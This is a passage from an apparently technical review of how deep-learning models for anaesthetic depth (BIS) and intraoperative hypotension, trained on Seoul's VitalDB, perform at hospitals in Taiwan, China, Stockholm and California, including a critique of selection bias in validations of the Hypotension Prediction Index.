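Kavuncu and colleagues matched the length of their windows, 60 seconds, to the monitor's own averaging. A new window starts every 5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share 55 seconds of EEG. Within each window, a short-time Fourier transform takes a 2-second slice, measures how strong each frequency is, moves on by half a second and repeats. This gives

(60 − 2) / 0.5 + 1 = 117 slices

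A 2-second slice can separate frequencies that are 0.5 Hz apart, so the range from 0 to 45 Hz gives 91 rows. Each EEG channel gets its own picture, called a spectrogram. Slow waves appear as a bright band at the bottom, and the alpha rhythm that propofol produces appears as another band near 10 Hz.

The picture then passes through a residual network, a type of network that first became popular for recognising photographs. It consists of blocks of small filters, each of which produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Each block adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. This makes a network with many layers easier to train.

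Kavuncu and colleagues use four stages of these blocks and add a squeeze-and-excitation step to each. This step averages each map to a single number, passes the averages through two small layers to get a weight between 0 and 1 for each map, and multiplies each map by its weight. For a deeply anaesthetised patient, a map of slow waves might get a weight of 0.9 and a map of fast activity 0.2. Because the weights depend on averages over the whole picture, a constant gain error at another hospital could change all the weights.

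The network condenses its input into 384 numbers, from which it computes three outputs. The first is an estimate of the current BIS. The second gives the probabilities that BIS is below 40 (deep anaesthesia) or at least 60 (light anaesthesia). The third gives the probability that BIS will reach 60 for the first time within 3, 5 or 10 minutes. The monitor's BIS values provide the training targets for all three. The network has 6.8 million weights but takes only about 3 milliseconds per window on an ordinary processor, so computing power is no obstacle to using it at other hospitals.

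Removing the squeeze-and-excitation steps raised the average error in Seoul from 3.27 to 4.08 points. Kavuncu and colleagues did not report how this simpler network performed in Taiwan, so it is unclear whether the 0.8-point improvement would hold at another hospital. The full network's average error was 1.4 points higher in Taiwan than in Seoul.

### The loss between Seoul and Taiwan

The team used 5,471 VitalDB operations for development and internal testing. The network lost more accuracy on some tasks than others when tested on the 24 NTUH patients.

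| Task | Measure | Seoul | Taiwan | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current BIS | MAE | 3.27 | 4.69 | +43% |
| Current BIS | RMSE | 5.48 | 6.63 | +21% |
| Deep anaesthesia now | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Light anaesthesia now | AUROC | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| BIS reaches 60 within 3 minutes | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| BIS reaches 60 within 5 minutes | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.81 | −0.10 |
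| BIS reaches 60 within 10 minutes | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.07 |

A fairly small systematic error could account for the whole increase in RMSE. The squared RMSE is the sum of the squared average bias and the variance of the errors around it. In Seoul the bias was only 0.24 points. If the errors in Taiwan had the same scatter and the network also read every patient too high or too low by a constant b, then

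b ≈ √(6.63² − 5.48²) ≈ 3.7 points

A hospital could correct a constant offset of this size by subtraction. But the loss might equally come from a few patients on whom the network fails badly, and subtraction would not help them. Kavuncu and colleagues report the bias and the error per operation for Seoul but not for Taiwan, so we can't tell from their results which is the case. The AUROCs for deep and light anaesthesia varied little with age or sex in their Seoul data, but a comparison within one hospital is weak evidence about how accuracy changes at another.

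The Taiwanese test has 1,901 windows, but the dataset's roughly 50 hours of recording would give about 36,000 at one every 5 seconds. Either the team used a much larger step between windows in Taiwan or the quality checks removed most of the data. If the checks left mainly clean EEG, the error on the full range of signals a monitor has to handle in practice is probably higher than 4.69.

The missing second EEG channel may have reduced accuracy less than one would expect. *Intraoperative Frontal Alpha-Band Power Correlates with Preoperative Neurocognitive Function in Older Adults* reports, from correspondence with the manufacturer's staff, that an older BIS monitor with the same type of sensor computes the index mainly from channel 1 and uses channel 2 to detect artefacts. Filling the empty slot with a copy of channel 1 would therefore preserve most of what determines BIS. But it is hard to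 predict how a network trained on two different signals will respond to two identical ones.

Still, an average error of 4.69 points looks respectable for these patients. Kriplani and colleagues' own locally trained network did worse, and they cite a random forest by Liu and colleagues that had an average error of 5.22 points on 24 subjects, apparently the same ones. The comparison with the random forest is only rough, because the studies probably did not score the same windows.

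### Why forecasts lose more than estimates of current depth

In Seoul, the network had an AUROC of 0.94 both for detecting deep anaesthesia and for predicting a BIS of 60 within three minutes. In Taiwan, the AUROC fell to 0.91 for detection and 0.82 for prediction. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, detection lost about 7% of its advantage over guessing and prediction lost about 27%.

The most likely explanation is that current BIS depends almost entirely on the recent EEG, while future BIS also depends on what people in the room do. Two patients can have identical EEGs and a BIS of 50, but one is having the wound closed and has just been taken off propofol, while the other has an hour of surgery left. Only the first is likely to reach 60 soon. Kavuncu and colleagues left out drug doses so that their model would not need a connection to infusion pumps. From EEG alone, the network can learn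 only how often a pattern preceded lighter anaesthesia in Seoul, which depends partly on when staff there reduce the drugs. At a hospital with different habits, the same EEG has a different probability of being followed by a BIS of 60, which is concept shift.

The definition of the event makes this worse because it counts only the first rise to 60 and excludes every window after it. In a smooth operation, that rise may not come until the patient wakes up at the end. The network may therefore be partly predicting the end of surgery, and the EEG in the last few minutes depends on how quickly the drugs used at that hospital wear off and how early the anaesthetist stops them.

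Forecasts are also more sensitive to small errors. An awake patient might have a BIS of 85 and an anaesthetised one 40, so an error of 4 points almost never changes their order. But a patient who will reach 60 in three minutes might now be at 48, and one who will stay asleep might be at 45, so the same error can easily reverse their order. The Taiwanese forecasting results depend on at most 24 events, because each operation contains at most one first rise.

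Jia's model for predicting nearly flat EEG lost even more accuracy outside Seoul. On 525 unseen Seoul operations, its AUROC was 0.89 when Jia measured flat EEG directly from the signal and 0.91 when the label came from the monitor's smoothed ratio. On 171 patients sedated for endoscopy in Europe, a reduced version of the model had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.74. This version used only raw EEG features and the patient's age because the European recordings came from a different monitor.

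The change of hospital is only partly responsible for this drop. Endoscopy patients receive light sedation, and only 6 of 9,348 half-minute stretches of EEG were more than 5% flat. Jia therefore had to test the model on a milder event, an unusually low EEG amplitude, which occurred in 21 of the patients. The 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.81. When Jia kept the same hospital and monitor but moved from propofol to inhaled anaesthetics, the AUROC for directly measured flat EEG fell only from 0.89 to 0.85.

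### A larger loss between two Korean hospitals

An earlier model by Hwang and colleagues (2023) takes 30 seconds of EEG and forecasts BIS 25 seconds ahead. It splits the EEG into the amplitude and phase of each frequency, and an attention mechanism, a set of learned weights, shows which of them influence the forecast. This forecast is easier than it sounds. If the monitor averages over 60 seconds, 35 of the 60 seconds behind the forecast value have already happened, and the model's input contains 30 of those.

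Kavuncu and colleagues cite an RMSE of 5.07 for this model on VitalDB and 8.61 on 90 patients from a second Korean centre, an increase of 70%. They also cite a fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.93 for light anaesthesia. These figures need some caution because Hwang and colleagues themselves report an overall RMSE of 6.61 and an AUROC of 0.94, without assigning either to one hospital. If 6.61 belongs to one hospital and the cited figure for the other is correct, the RMSE rose by about 30% instead of 70%. Kavuncu and colleagues also list a sample size of 5,566 for VitalDB, but this counts all its operations with BIS and may not be the number Hwang's team used.

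Even a 30% increase between Hwang's two Korean hospitals is larger than the 21% between Seoul and Taiwan. Geographical distance evidently predicts the domain gap poorly, and ethnicity can't explain much of a loss within one country. But the comparison involves two different models and two small cohorts, so the ranking of the two losses could easily be due to chance or network design.

### Models that start from drug doses

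Some models estimate BIS without any EEG, from the drugs the patient has received. He, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *A Transformer-based Prediction Method for Depth of Anesthesia During Target-controlled Infusion*, use the last 30 minutes of propofol and remifentanil infusion, together with age, sex, height and weight. The conventional approach is a pharmacological formula. It first estimates the concentration of each drug at its site of action in the brain, then combines the two:

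U = propofol / 4.47 + remifentanil / 19.3

BIS = 98 / (1 + U^1.43)

With no drug, U is 0 and BIS is 98, the value for an awake patient. The typical VitalDB patient in He's training data had drug concentrations of 3.02 and 3.73, so U is about 0.87 and the formula gives a BIS of about 54. The typical recorded BIS was 41, so the formula is about 13 points too high even for an average patient. He and colleagues train a network to correct it.

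They used 332 VitalDB operations, 180 of them for training, and then 44 patients from a hospital in China. They fine-tuned the network on 20 of the Chinese patients before testing it on the other 24, so this was not direct transfer. They compared the network with the plain formula and with an LSTM, an older type of network for time series, which they also fine-tuned.

| Method | RMSE in Seoul | RMSE in China | Increase |
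| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacological formula | 15.64 | 17.94 | 2.30 |
| LSTM | 10.20 | 13.23 | 3.03 |
| He and colleagues' network | 9.52 | 12.08 | 2.56 |

The formula's error rose by almost as much as the network's, even though its parameters were fixed and not learned from VitalDB. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from the Chinese patients being harder to predict, rather than from the network overfitting to the Seoul data. The standard deviation of median BIS across patients was 10.1 points in China, compared with 5.4 in the Seoul training data. If patients on similar doses differ that much, no dose-based model can be very accurate. The recording may also have contributed, since the Chinese system stored BIS only every 5 seconds and the team filled in the values between.

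This reasoning is weakened because the formula's error is mostly a constant overestimate, which may hide how the formula responds to the new patients, and because fine-tuning had already removed part of the network's gap. He and colleagues do not report the error before fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much accuracy this network loses in direct transfer. Even so, a fixed formula is a simple control that would make the EEG studies easier to interpret. The same research group reports results for VitalDB and a local cohort in *A Deep Learning Framework for Anesthesia Depth Prediction from Drug Infusion History*, but the group trained the model afresh on the local patients, so the local error does not measure transfer.

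The change of hospital affected some phases of the operation more than others. He's network had the same error at both hospitals during the first ten minutes (12.9), but its error rose from 8.5 to 11.0 in the long middle part and from 12.4 to 15.1 during waking. Differences in local practice may matter more in the middle part because anaesthetists are adjusting the doses to the patient and the surgery, but the study does not test this explanation.

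### Recent models with little or no local test of depth

Newer models have added little direct evidence. *AnesNet* (2026) predicts anaesthetic depth 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead, with an average error of 4.90 points among 2,803 patients. Kavuncu and colleagues list VitalDB as its only dataset in their comparison.

Perdereau, Loison and colleagues (2026), in *ReMAP*, tried a VitalDB model at another hospital. Their network learns from unlabelled EEG by placing similar stretches of a recording close together in an abstract space, and a simple model then estimates BIS from the position in that space. On 173 held-out VitalDB patients, the average error was 3.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the same network trained directly on BIS. They then applied the network without fine-tuning to 178 patients in Paris, whose EEG came from a different recording system. The Paris dataset has no depth index, so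 nobody can calculate an error in depth there.

In Paris, they could test how the EEG related to patients' health over the next 30 months. After adjustment for age, position in the space separated patients who later died or declined cognitively from the others with an AUROC of 0.86. The network thus still extracts useful information from Parisian EEG, but simple measures of EEG power did equally well, and the classifier applied to the network's output was trained on the Paris outcomes. A model can therefore be described as having "validation across two cohorts" without any evidence that its depth estimates transfer.

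*SPOTR* describes a network pretrained without labels on 20 collections of physiological signals, including VitalDB. The team then froze the network and trained only a final layer, on labelled recordings from the Taiwanese patients at NTUH, to sort 30-second stretches into four levels of anaesthesia. On held-out patients it reached an AUROC of 0.88, while four other pretrained networks scored between 0.55 and 0.64. Its features evidently suit Taiwanese EEG better than theirs do. But because the final layer learned from local labels, the 0.88 doesn't measure how well a model would perform at a new hospital without local training.

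The six models compare as follows. The figures for Hwang and colleagues are those that Kavuncu and colleagues cite.

| Study | Input and target | Source dataset | Local cohort | Adaptation | Source result | Local result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kavuncu and colleagues | EEG, current BIS | VitalDB, 5,471 operations | Taiwan, 24 | None | RMSE 5.48 | RMSE 6.63 |
| Hwang and colleagues | EEG, BIS in 25 seconds | VitalDB, up to 5,566 operations | Korea, 90 | None reported | RMSE 5.07 | RMSE 8.61 |
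| He and colleagues | Drug doses, BIS | VitalDB, 332 operations | China, 44 | Fine-tuned on 20 | RMSE 9.52 | RMSE 12.08 |
| Jia | EEG, flat EEG within 5 minutes | VitalDB, 3,214 operations | Europe, 171 | None, but fewer inputs and a milder event | AUROC 0.89 to 0.91 | AUROC 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Perdereau and colleagues | EEG, current BIS | VitalDB, 861 patients | Paris, 178 | None | MAE 3.2 | No BIS recorded |
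| *SPOTR* | EEG, four depth levels | 20 datasets including VitalDB | Taiwan, 23 | Final layer trained locally | None | AUROC 0.88 |

Only the studies in the first two rows tested BIS estimates from an unadapted model, on 114 local patients in total. Across these two studies and the fine-tuned model of He and colleagues, the RMSE rose by roughly 20 to 70%. This is an increase of between 1 and 4 BIS points, and the recommended range is 20 points wide.

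### What agreement with a BIS monitor can show

A model whose BIS error barely changes between two hospitals can still misjudge patients' depth of anaesthesia at both, because the error measures only the distance from the monitor's output. The manufacturer's algorithm is essentially the same wherever hospitals use its monitors. If a hospital replaced the network with the BIS algorithm itself, the error would be zero in Seoul, in Taiwan and everywhere else, even for patients whose BIS is misleading because of ketamine or muscle activity.

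The input comes from the monitor too. *Time-trend analysis of the center frequency of the intrinsic mode function* notes that one BIS monitor had already preprocessed the EEG it exported. When both hospitals record this way, the network receives the same kind of cleaned signal that the monitor's algorithm uses, and has to reproduce that algorithm's output. This is about the easiest transfer test. A hospital that records EEG with its own amplifier should expect a larger loss of accuracy than the one between Seoul and Taiwan. A test with the same type of sensor in both places can't establish what Kavuncu and colleagues argue, that a model based only on EEG is independent of hardware.

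They acknowledge that BIS is a surrogate and that their network may learn its errors. They think two features of the model reduce the problem: it warns before BIS reaches 60, and it shows which frequencies influenced each output. Neither really helps, because the warning only predicts the same index, and the frequency analysis can show that slow waves drive the BIS estimate but not that the estimate correctly reflects whether the patient is conscious.

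Perdereau and colleagues cite a finding that commercial depth indices disagree on identical EEG in roughly two-thirds of cases. If monitors disagree that often, a transfer loss of 1.4 BIS points is probably not the largest source of error in assessing the patient's state.

One alternative is to train models on anaesthetists' ratings. *Sample Entropy Analysis of EEG Signals via Artificial Neural Networks* did this with 64 patients at the Taiwanese hospital. The review *Artificial intelligence and EEG during anesthesia* (2026) describes a network trained on such ratings whose output correlated with them at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.62 for BIS. Training on this kind of rating probably gave the network some advantage over BIS, which was not trained that way. Anaesthetists at two hospitals may also rate the same patient differently, a problem that a shared BIS algorithm avoids.

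Scores of responsiveness, which record whether a patient reacts to a voice or a touch, depend less on opinion. Jia tested the flat-EEG model against these scores in the European endoscopy recordings. It ranked deeply sedated patients above responsive ones with an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Jia takes this as a sign that the model specifically detects flat EEG, which hardly occurs under light sedation. It also means that a model can predict one EEG sign of deep anaesthesia well in Seoul and still be useless for predicting whether a sedated patient elsewhere will respond.

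## How well do blood-pressure models transfer between hospitals?

Blood pressure is a more straightforward target than depth of anaesthesia. A catheter in the artery measures it directly, so the label doesn't depend on a manufacturer's secret formula. But a hypotension model predicts future blood pressure, so its accuracy depends partly on what the staff do next. The same is true of the BIS forecasts that lost so much accuracy in Taiwan.

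In *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, Chaari, Winski and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually complete test between VitalDB and Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. They tested the same network's transfer in both directions and measured how well current blood pressure alone predicts hypotension.

### How the Stockholm study set up the task

The Swedish cohort consists of 419 patients who had open abdominal surgery in 2023 and 2024. Chaari and colleagues selected 438 VitalDB patients who had similar operations (the matched group) and 1,526 who had other operations, most of them keyhole or robotic and nearly a third thoracic. All patients were adults under general anaesthesia for more than two hours. The team reduced the VitalDB recordings from Seoul from 500 samples per second to the 125 used in Stockholm.

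Each example starts at a random moment, on average about three minutes after the previous one. Suppose one starts at 10:00:00. The team checks that the patient has no hypotension (MAP below 65 mmHg) from then until 10:01:20, and the network receives the pressure wave from the last 20 seconds of that period. If an episode of hypotension begins in the next five minutes, up to 10:06:20, the example is positive. If one begins in the minute after that, the team discards the example, because an alarm would have been slightly early rather than wrong. If no episode has begun by 10:07:20, the example is negative.

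Many earlier studies left a gap of at least two minutes between the input and the event. Here an episode can begin one second after the input ends, which makes some positive examples easy to predict. The negative examples are harder than usual because the patient's pressure can have any value, including the range between 65 and 75 mmHg that Chaari and colleagues call the grey zone.

Chaari and colleagues adapted a seven-layer convolutional network from *Deep learning models for the prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (2021), which they chose because several newer designs performed about as well. For comparison, they predicted risk from only the mean pressure over the same 20 seconds, with lower pressure meaning higher risk. This rule isn't trained on data from either hospital, so, like the pharmacological formula for BIS, it shows how hard each hospital's patients are to predict.

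### Stockholm and Seoul in both directions

The table gives the AUROC for each combination. The last row needs no training.

| Trained on | Tested in Stockholm | Tested in Seoul, matched | Tested in Seoul, other operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholm | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.706 |
| Seoul, matched | 0.633 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
| Seoul, other operations | 0.638 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
| Current pressure only | 0.619 | 0.785 | 0.798 |

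A network trained on the matched Seoul patients scores 0.803 in Seoul and 0.633 in Stockholm, and nearly all of that drop comes from Swedish patients being harder to predict. A network trained in Stockholm scores only 0.644 there, which is 0.011 better than the Seoul network and within the margin of error. The pressure rule fell by almost the same amount, from 0.785 to 0.619, even though it was not trained on Seoul data.

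From Stockholm to Seoul, comparing the network's scores at the two hospitals instead overstates how well it transfers. The Stockholm network scores higher on the matched Seoul patients (0.683) than at home (0.644), but a locally trained network reaches 0.803 on those same Seoul patients. The pressure rule reaches 0.785, so the blood pressure already on the monitor would give an anaesthetist in Seoul better warnings than the Stockholm network.

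Chaari and colleagues conclude instead that models trained in Stockholm, where borderline cases are common, adapted better than models trained in Seoul. That follows if one compares each network's score at the new hospital with its score at its home hospital, but this comparison mixes the effect of changing hospitals with the difficulty of the new patients. If one compares networks on the same test patients, the Seoul networks lose almost nothing and the Stockholm network loses 0.10 to 0.12.

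Cohort size cannot explain this, since the matched groups are nearly equal in size and the Swedish patients had more hypotensive episodes each (7.7 against 4.5). One untested possibility is that current pressure predicts so little in Stockholm that the network trained there did not come to rely on it, and instead used details of the wave that mean something else in Seoul. The Stockholm network's confidence interval in Seoul is about ±0.05, compared with ±0.01 for the local network, which would fit a network that learned something slightly different each time it was trained.

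The type of operation affected performance much less than the hospital did. Within VitalDB, performance fell by 0.011 when a network trained on the other operations was tested on the matched ones, and did not fall when the training and test operations were swapped.

The network also did little better than the pressure reading alone. Its AUROC was higher by 0.025 in Stockholm, 0.018 in the matched Seoul group and 0.008 in the other. With the alarm set to go off for 20% of negative examples, the network caught 39% of the positive examples in Stockholm and the pressure rule caught 40%. In the matched Seoul group, they caught 66% and 63%. Chaari and colleagues suspect that the network mainly learned to read MAP from the wave. That would explain why the Seoul networks transferred so well, because low pressure is a warning sign at any hospital.

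### Why Stockholm's patients are harder to predict

In Stockholm, 49% of the non-hypotensive events lay between 65 and 75 mmHg, compared with 18 to 20% in the two Seoul groups. This is because the Swedish patients had lower pressures, with a MAP that averaged 74 mmHg during surgery, against 82 in the matched Seoul group and 84 in the other. Their MAP also varied much less between patients, with a standard deviation of 4.3 mmHg, against more than 9 in the Seoul groups. Chaari and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists in Stockholm were aiming for a pressure near 75 mmHg rather than well above it.

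This is plausible but hard to separate from other differences. The Swedish patients were sicker, with 40% having severe systemic disease by the usual anaesthetic grading, compared with 10% of the matched Korean patients. Hanging the pressure sensors 10 cm lower at one hospital than at the other would also produce roughly the 8 mmHg difference in average pressure, although nothing in the study suggests that this happened.

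Low pressures make hypotension harder to predict because they remove the easiest negative examples. A patient in Seoul who is steady at 88 mmHg is clearly safe for the next five minutes. In Stockholm, the typical steady patient is at 76 mmHg, and the typical patient about to become hypotensive is at 74. In *Dynamic machine-learning model for early prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, Long, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in patients at a hospital in Fuzhou, China. Their model had an AUROC of 0.81 when the current pressure was at least 75 mmHg, 0.69 at 70–74 mmHg, and 0.66 at 65–69 mmHg.

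Chaari and colleagues report two different sets of figures for the difference in average pressure between negative and positive examples. In their table of patient characteristics, the difference is 5.0 mmHg for Stockholm and 16.3 and 18.9 mmHg for the Seoul groups. In the text, it is 2.4 mmHg for Stockholm and 11.2 to 12.0 mmHg for Seoul. The text figures are more credible because they match the averages reported alongside them (76 against about 74 mmHg in Stockholm).

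A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Chaari and colleagues resampled the examples by pressure until the difference between positive and negative examples was 5.0 mmHg in all three groups. The AUROC in Stockholm then rose from 0.64 to 0.72, which would be strange if the difference there had been 5.0 mmHg from the start. In the Seoul groups it fell from about 0.80 to 0.72 and 0.73. So the three groups were about equally hard to predict once their pressure differences were about equal. It is not entirely clear how the resampling worked, since drawing equally from both classes at every pressure, as they describe, should have brought the difference close to zero.

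### The dispute over borderline pressures

Many earlier studies excluded the borderline range, which has led to a long argument about the best-known commercial model, the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI). HPI, sold by Edwards Lifesciences, converts 23 features of the arterial wave into a score from 0 to 100. Its reported AUROC in the original validation was 0.95 five minutes before hypotension.

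Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed that the published curve looked too good. At one alarm setting, the index detected more than 60% of hypotensive events with practically no false alarms. They traced this to how the developers had chosen their examples. Positive examples were taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was, and negative examples came from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg, so in these data a MAP below 75 was always followed by hypotension.

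A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Take the rule "sound the alarm below 75 mmHg", and suppose that 60% of the moments before hypotension are below that line at both hospitals. Suppose also that 49% of the calm moments are below it in Stockholm and 20% in Seoul. For a rule with only two outputs, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

Stockholm: (0.60 + 0.51) / 2 ≈ 0.56

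Seoul: (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70

Now remove every calm moment below 75 mmHg. The rule can no longer give a false alarm, so its specificity is 1 at both hospitals:

(0.60 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.80

When borderline pressures are excluded, the same rule that performed uselessly to moderately well appears respectable, and the difference between the hospitals disappears. Hospitals that differ mainly in how many patients they keep at borderline pressures will look alike in a study that leaves those pressures out. An external validation that selects its data this way can therefore report excellent transfer but reveal little about how the model would perform in use.

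The selection may also have damaged the index. If a pressure below 75 always meant hypotension in the training data, the other features could only make predictions worse in that range, and training would have pushed their weights towards zero. Enevoldsen and Vistisen present this as speculation because the formula is secret. Of the eight later validation studies they reviewed, three used the same selection, and three more had similarly lopsided curves but didn't explain how they chose their negatives. One study avoided the problem by sampling both positives and negatives a fixed time before the event. Its AUROC was 0.77, but it included only 77 hypotensive events.

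A much simpler method extends a straight line through the current MAP and the value a minute earlier. With the same selection of examples, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 for hypotension two minutes ahead, but without that selection it predicted no better than the current MAP alone.

Deep-learning models have the same selection bias. *Predicting intraoperative hypotension using deep learning with waveforms of arterial blood pressure* describes a network trained only on clear cases, with MAP below 65 or above 75 mmHg, and lists this among its limitations. In *The Effect of Selection Bias on the Performance*, Yang, Celi and colleagues (2025) used real-world samples from a public database to examine the bias in a deep-learning model. The team includes Hyung-Chul Lee and Chul-Woo Jung, who helped create VitalDB.

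In defence of the index, Davies, Sessler and Jian (2024) compared two ways of testing it on data from earlier studies, in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. A backwards analysis starts from known episodes of hypotension and looks at the index some minutes before. A forwards analysis takes the index as it appears during the operation and looks at what happens next, so it also counts alarms at borderline pressures. In a conference abstract on the same question, *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the original validation left out the grey zone. Both sides therefore agree on what the developers did, but disagree about how much it matters. Four of the abstract's ten authors work for Edwards.

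A forwards analysis answers the criticism of the tests but not the criticism of the training, because the index still learned from the selected examples. Answering the second criticism requires comparing the index with plain MAP on the same patients. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in a prospective study, *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, and found that the index had no advantage over a pressure threshold.

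*Con: the Hypotension Prediction Index is not a validated predictor* (2024), a position paper by critics of the index, calls for the index to be revalidated or completely redeveloped. It also discusses an erratum that retracted the main conclusion of one validation study. In contrast, Long and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies with a pooled AUROC of 0.90. But pooling does not remove a bias that many of the studies share, and the meta-analysis also found the advantage over ordinary pressure monitoring uncertain.

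The critics have the stronger case because their explanation follows from the published definition of the negative examples. Chaari and colleagues also found, in two countries, that a network and MAP alone performed almost equally well. An AUROC above 0.9 for hypotension is a reason to check which pressures the study left out before comparing hospitals.

### Seoul and California in both directions

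The models in *VitalBench*, a benchmark by Cai and colleagues, forecast the vital signs themselves, which avoids the problem of choosing positive and negative examples. They receive 30 minutes of data and predict the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 minutes. To test transfer between VitalDB, from Seoul, and the SIS part of MOVER, from Irvine, Cai and colleagues reduced the VitalDB data to one reading a minute.

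The table gives the average error in Irvine for each of six types of model, after training in Irvine and after training in Seoul.

| Model | MAE, trained in Irvine | MAE, trained in Seoul | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MambaTS | 0.048 | 0.051 | +6% |
| iTransformer | 0.052 | 0.063 | +21% |
| FourierGNN | 0.057 | 0.070 | +23% |
| PatchTST | 0.060 | 0.064 | +7% |
| S4 | 0.065 | 0.067 | +3% |
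| DLinear | 0.073 | 0.077 | +5% |

These errors must be on a standardised scale. Cai and colleagues say they are in each variable's original units, but an average error of 0.05 mmHg or 0.05 beats per minute is impossibly small for a forecast. The errors therefore show the relative loss of accuracy but not its size in mmHg. They are also averaged over all the vital signs, not just blood pressure.

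Performance fell much more for some models than for others. PatchTST, S4 and DLinear, which forecast each vital sign separately, lost 3 to 7%, though they were the least accurate models to begin with. iTransformer and FourierGNN, which use the relations between vital signs, lost more than 20%. These relations probably depend on local practice. The Seoul data covers intravenous propofol and remifentanil, while the Irvine data also includes inhaled anaesthetics and drugs that raise blood pressure, so what a model learns in Seoul about how pressure follows propofol is of limited use in Irvine. But MambaTS also combines the vital signs and lost only 6%, so this explanation is incomplete.

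Transfer reduced accuracy most in the shortest forecasts. FourierGNN's error one minute ahead rose by half, from 0.041 to 0.062, but its error 30 minutes ahead rose only from 0.077 to 0.082. Much of the change in blood pressure over 30 minutes is unpredictable even for a local model, so there is less accuracy to lose in transfer.

In the opposite direction, from Irvine to Seoul, only MambaTS can be compared fairly. Its error was 0.046 whether it had trained in Irvine or in Seoul, and its RMSE was slightly higher after training in Irvine (0.077, against 0.075). The other models' in-hospital results for Seoul come from the original data, which has a reading every 5 seconds, while the transfer results use one reading a minute. Any difference between the two could therefore come from the change of time step as well as the change of hospital.

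Cai and colleagues attribute the better transfer from Irvine to its larger dataset, which has 3,221 operations against 962. That may be right, since the models that combine vital signs improved with more training data in a separate experiment. But Irvine may also have more varied patients or a more useful record of drugs, and a comparison of only two hospitals can't separate these explanations from sample size. Training on a random 962 of the Irvine operations and testing in Seoul again would be an easy way to separate them.

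### Models from Nanjing, Bucheon and Fuzhou

Some groups train on their own hospital's patients and use VitalDB as the outside test. In *Transformer-based deep learning model for real-time prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 319,699 operations from one hospital in Nanjing, about 50 times as many as VitalDB contains, and trained on 80% of them. Their network uses routine vital signs at one-minute intervals, without pressure waveforms or drug doses. They tested it on the remaining Nanjing patients and on 5,260 VitalDB operations.

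| Minutes ahead | AUROC, Nanjing | AUROC, Seoul | Sensitivity, Nanjing | Sensitivity, Seoul | Specificity, Nanjing | Specificity, Seoul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.957 | 0.723 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.883 | 0.934 | 0.706 | 0.521 |
| 15 | 0.882 | 0.822 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.647 | 0.516 |

When the network predicted hypotension five minutes ahead, its AUROC was nearly the same in Seoul as in Nanjing. But it gave false alarms in 46% of the negative examples in Seoul, compared with 28% in Nanjing, and the share of alarms that were true fell from 47% in Nanjing to 34% in Seoul. The published figures imply that about 20% of the Seoul examples were positive, compared with 22% in Nanjing. That difference alone would have reduced the share of true alarms only to about 45%. The rest of the fall came from the network's lower specificity in Seoul.

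Zhu and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities were as well calibrated in Seoul as in Nanjing, with an average error below one percentage point at five minutes. Similar calibration is hard to reconcile with the large change in specificity, unless the two tests used different alarm thresholds.

The network's score fell more at the new hospital for longer forecasts, by 0.06 at 15 minutes. XGBoost, a simpler model built from decision trees, matched the network's 15-minute score in Nanjing but lost only half as much, falling from 0.882 to 0.853. Training on hundreds of thousands of operations evidently did not give the more complex network an advantage at a new hospital.

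This model's AUROC of 0.90 on VitalDB may be higher than the 0.80 of Chaari and colleagues' network only because its examples were easier to predict. Chaari and colleagues discarded every example in which the patient was already hypotensive, and the published figures imply that only 6 to 8% of their Seoul examples were positive. In Zhu's data, 20% were positive, which suggests that many of the positive examples came from patients whose pressure was already low. Predicting that hypotension will continue is much easier than predicting that it will start. In Fuzhou, the AUROC of Long and colleagues' model dropped from 0.857 to 0.827 when they left out periods with a current MAP below 65 mmHg. *Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension* also examines this choice by training and testing models with and without such periods.

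Cuff measurements may have made Zhu's prediction task even easier, because the team repeated each reading until the next one arrived. A reading of 60 mmHg in the input may therefore also fill the first minutes of the period the model had to predict.

Long and colleagues then tested their Fuzhou model on 248 patients at a hospital in Xiamen, in the same province, and the AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894. Because the model was trained in Fuzhou, the Xiamen patients were presumably easier to predict. The two cohorts were very similar in age, illness and type of surgery, and both hospitals used the same model of monitor. Even so, several of the team's models underestimated the risk in Xiamen until the team recalibrated them. The size of the transfer loss is unknown for both this test and the Nanjing network's test in Seoul, because neither included a locally trained model for comparison.

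An older Korean model was trained on a much narrower group, patients in Bucheon having their gallbladder removed by keyhole surgery. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction Model Based on Systematic Feature Engineering and Machine Learning* reports that the model performed worse on 983 VitalDB recordings, especially in precision, the share of alarms that are true. The paper attributes the fall to the wider range of operations in Seoul. That may be part of the reason, although changing the type of operation within VitalDB barely reduced the performance of Chaari and colleagues' network. Precision can also fall because hypotension is less common at the second hospital, even if the model works equally well at both.

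### The same model where hypotension is rarer

Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.72, as the Nanjing network had at home. The share of its alarms that are true also depends on the prevalence, meaning how often hypotension follows:

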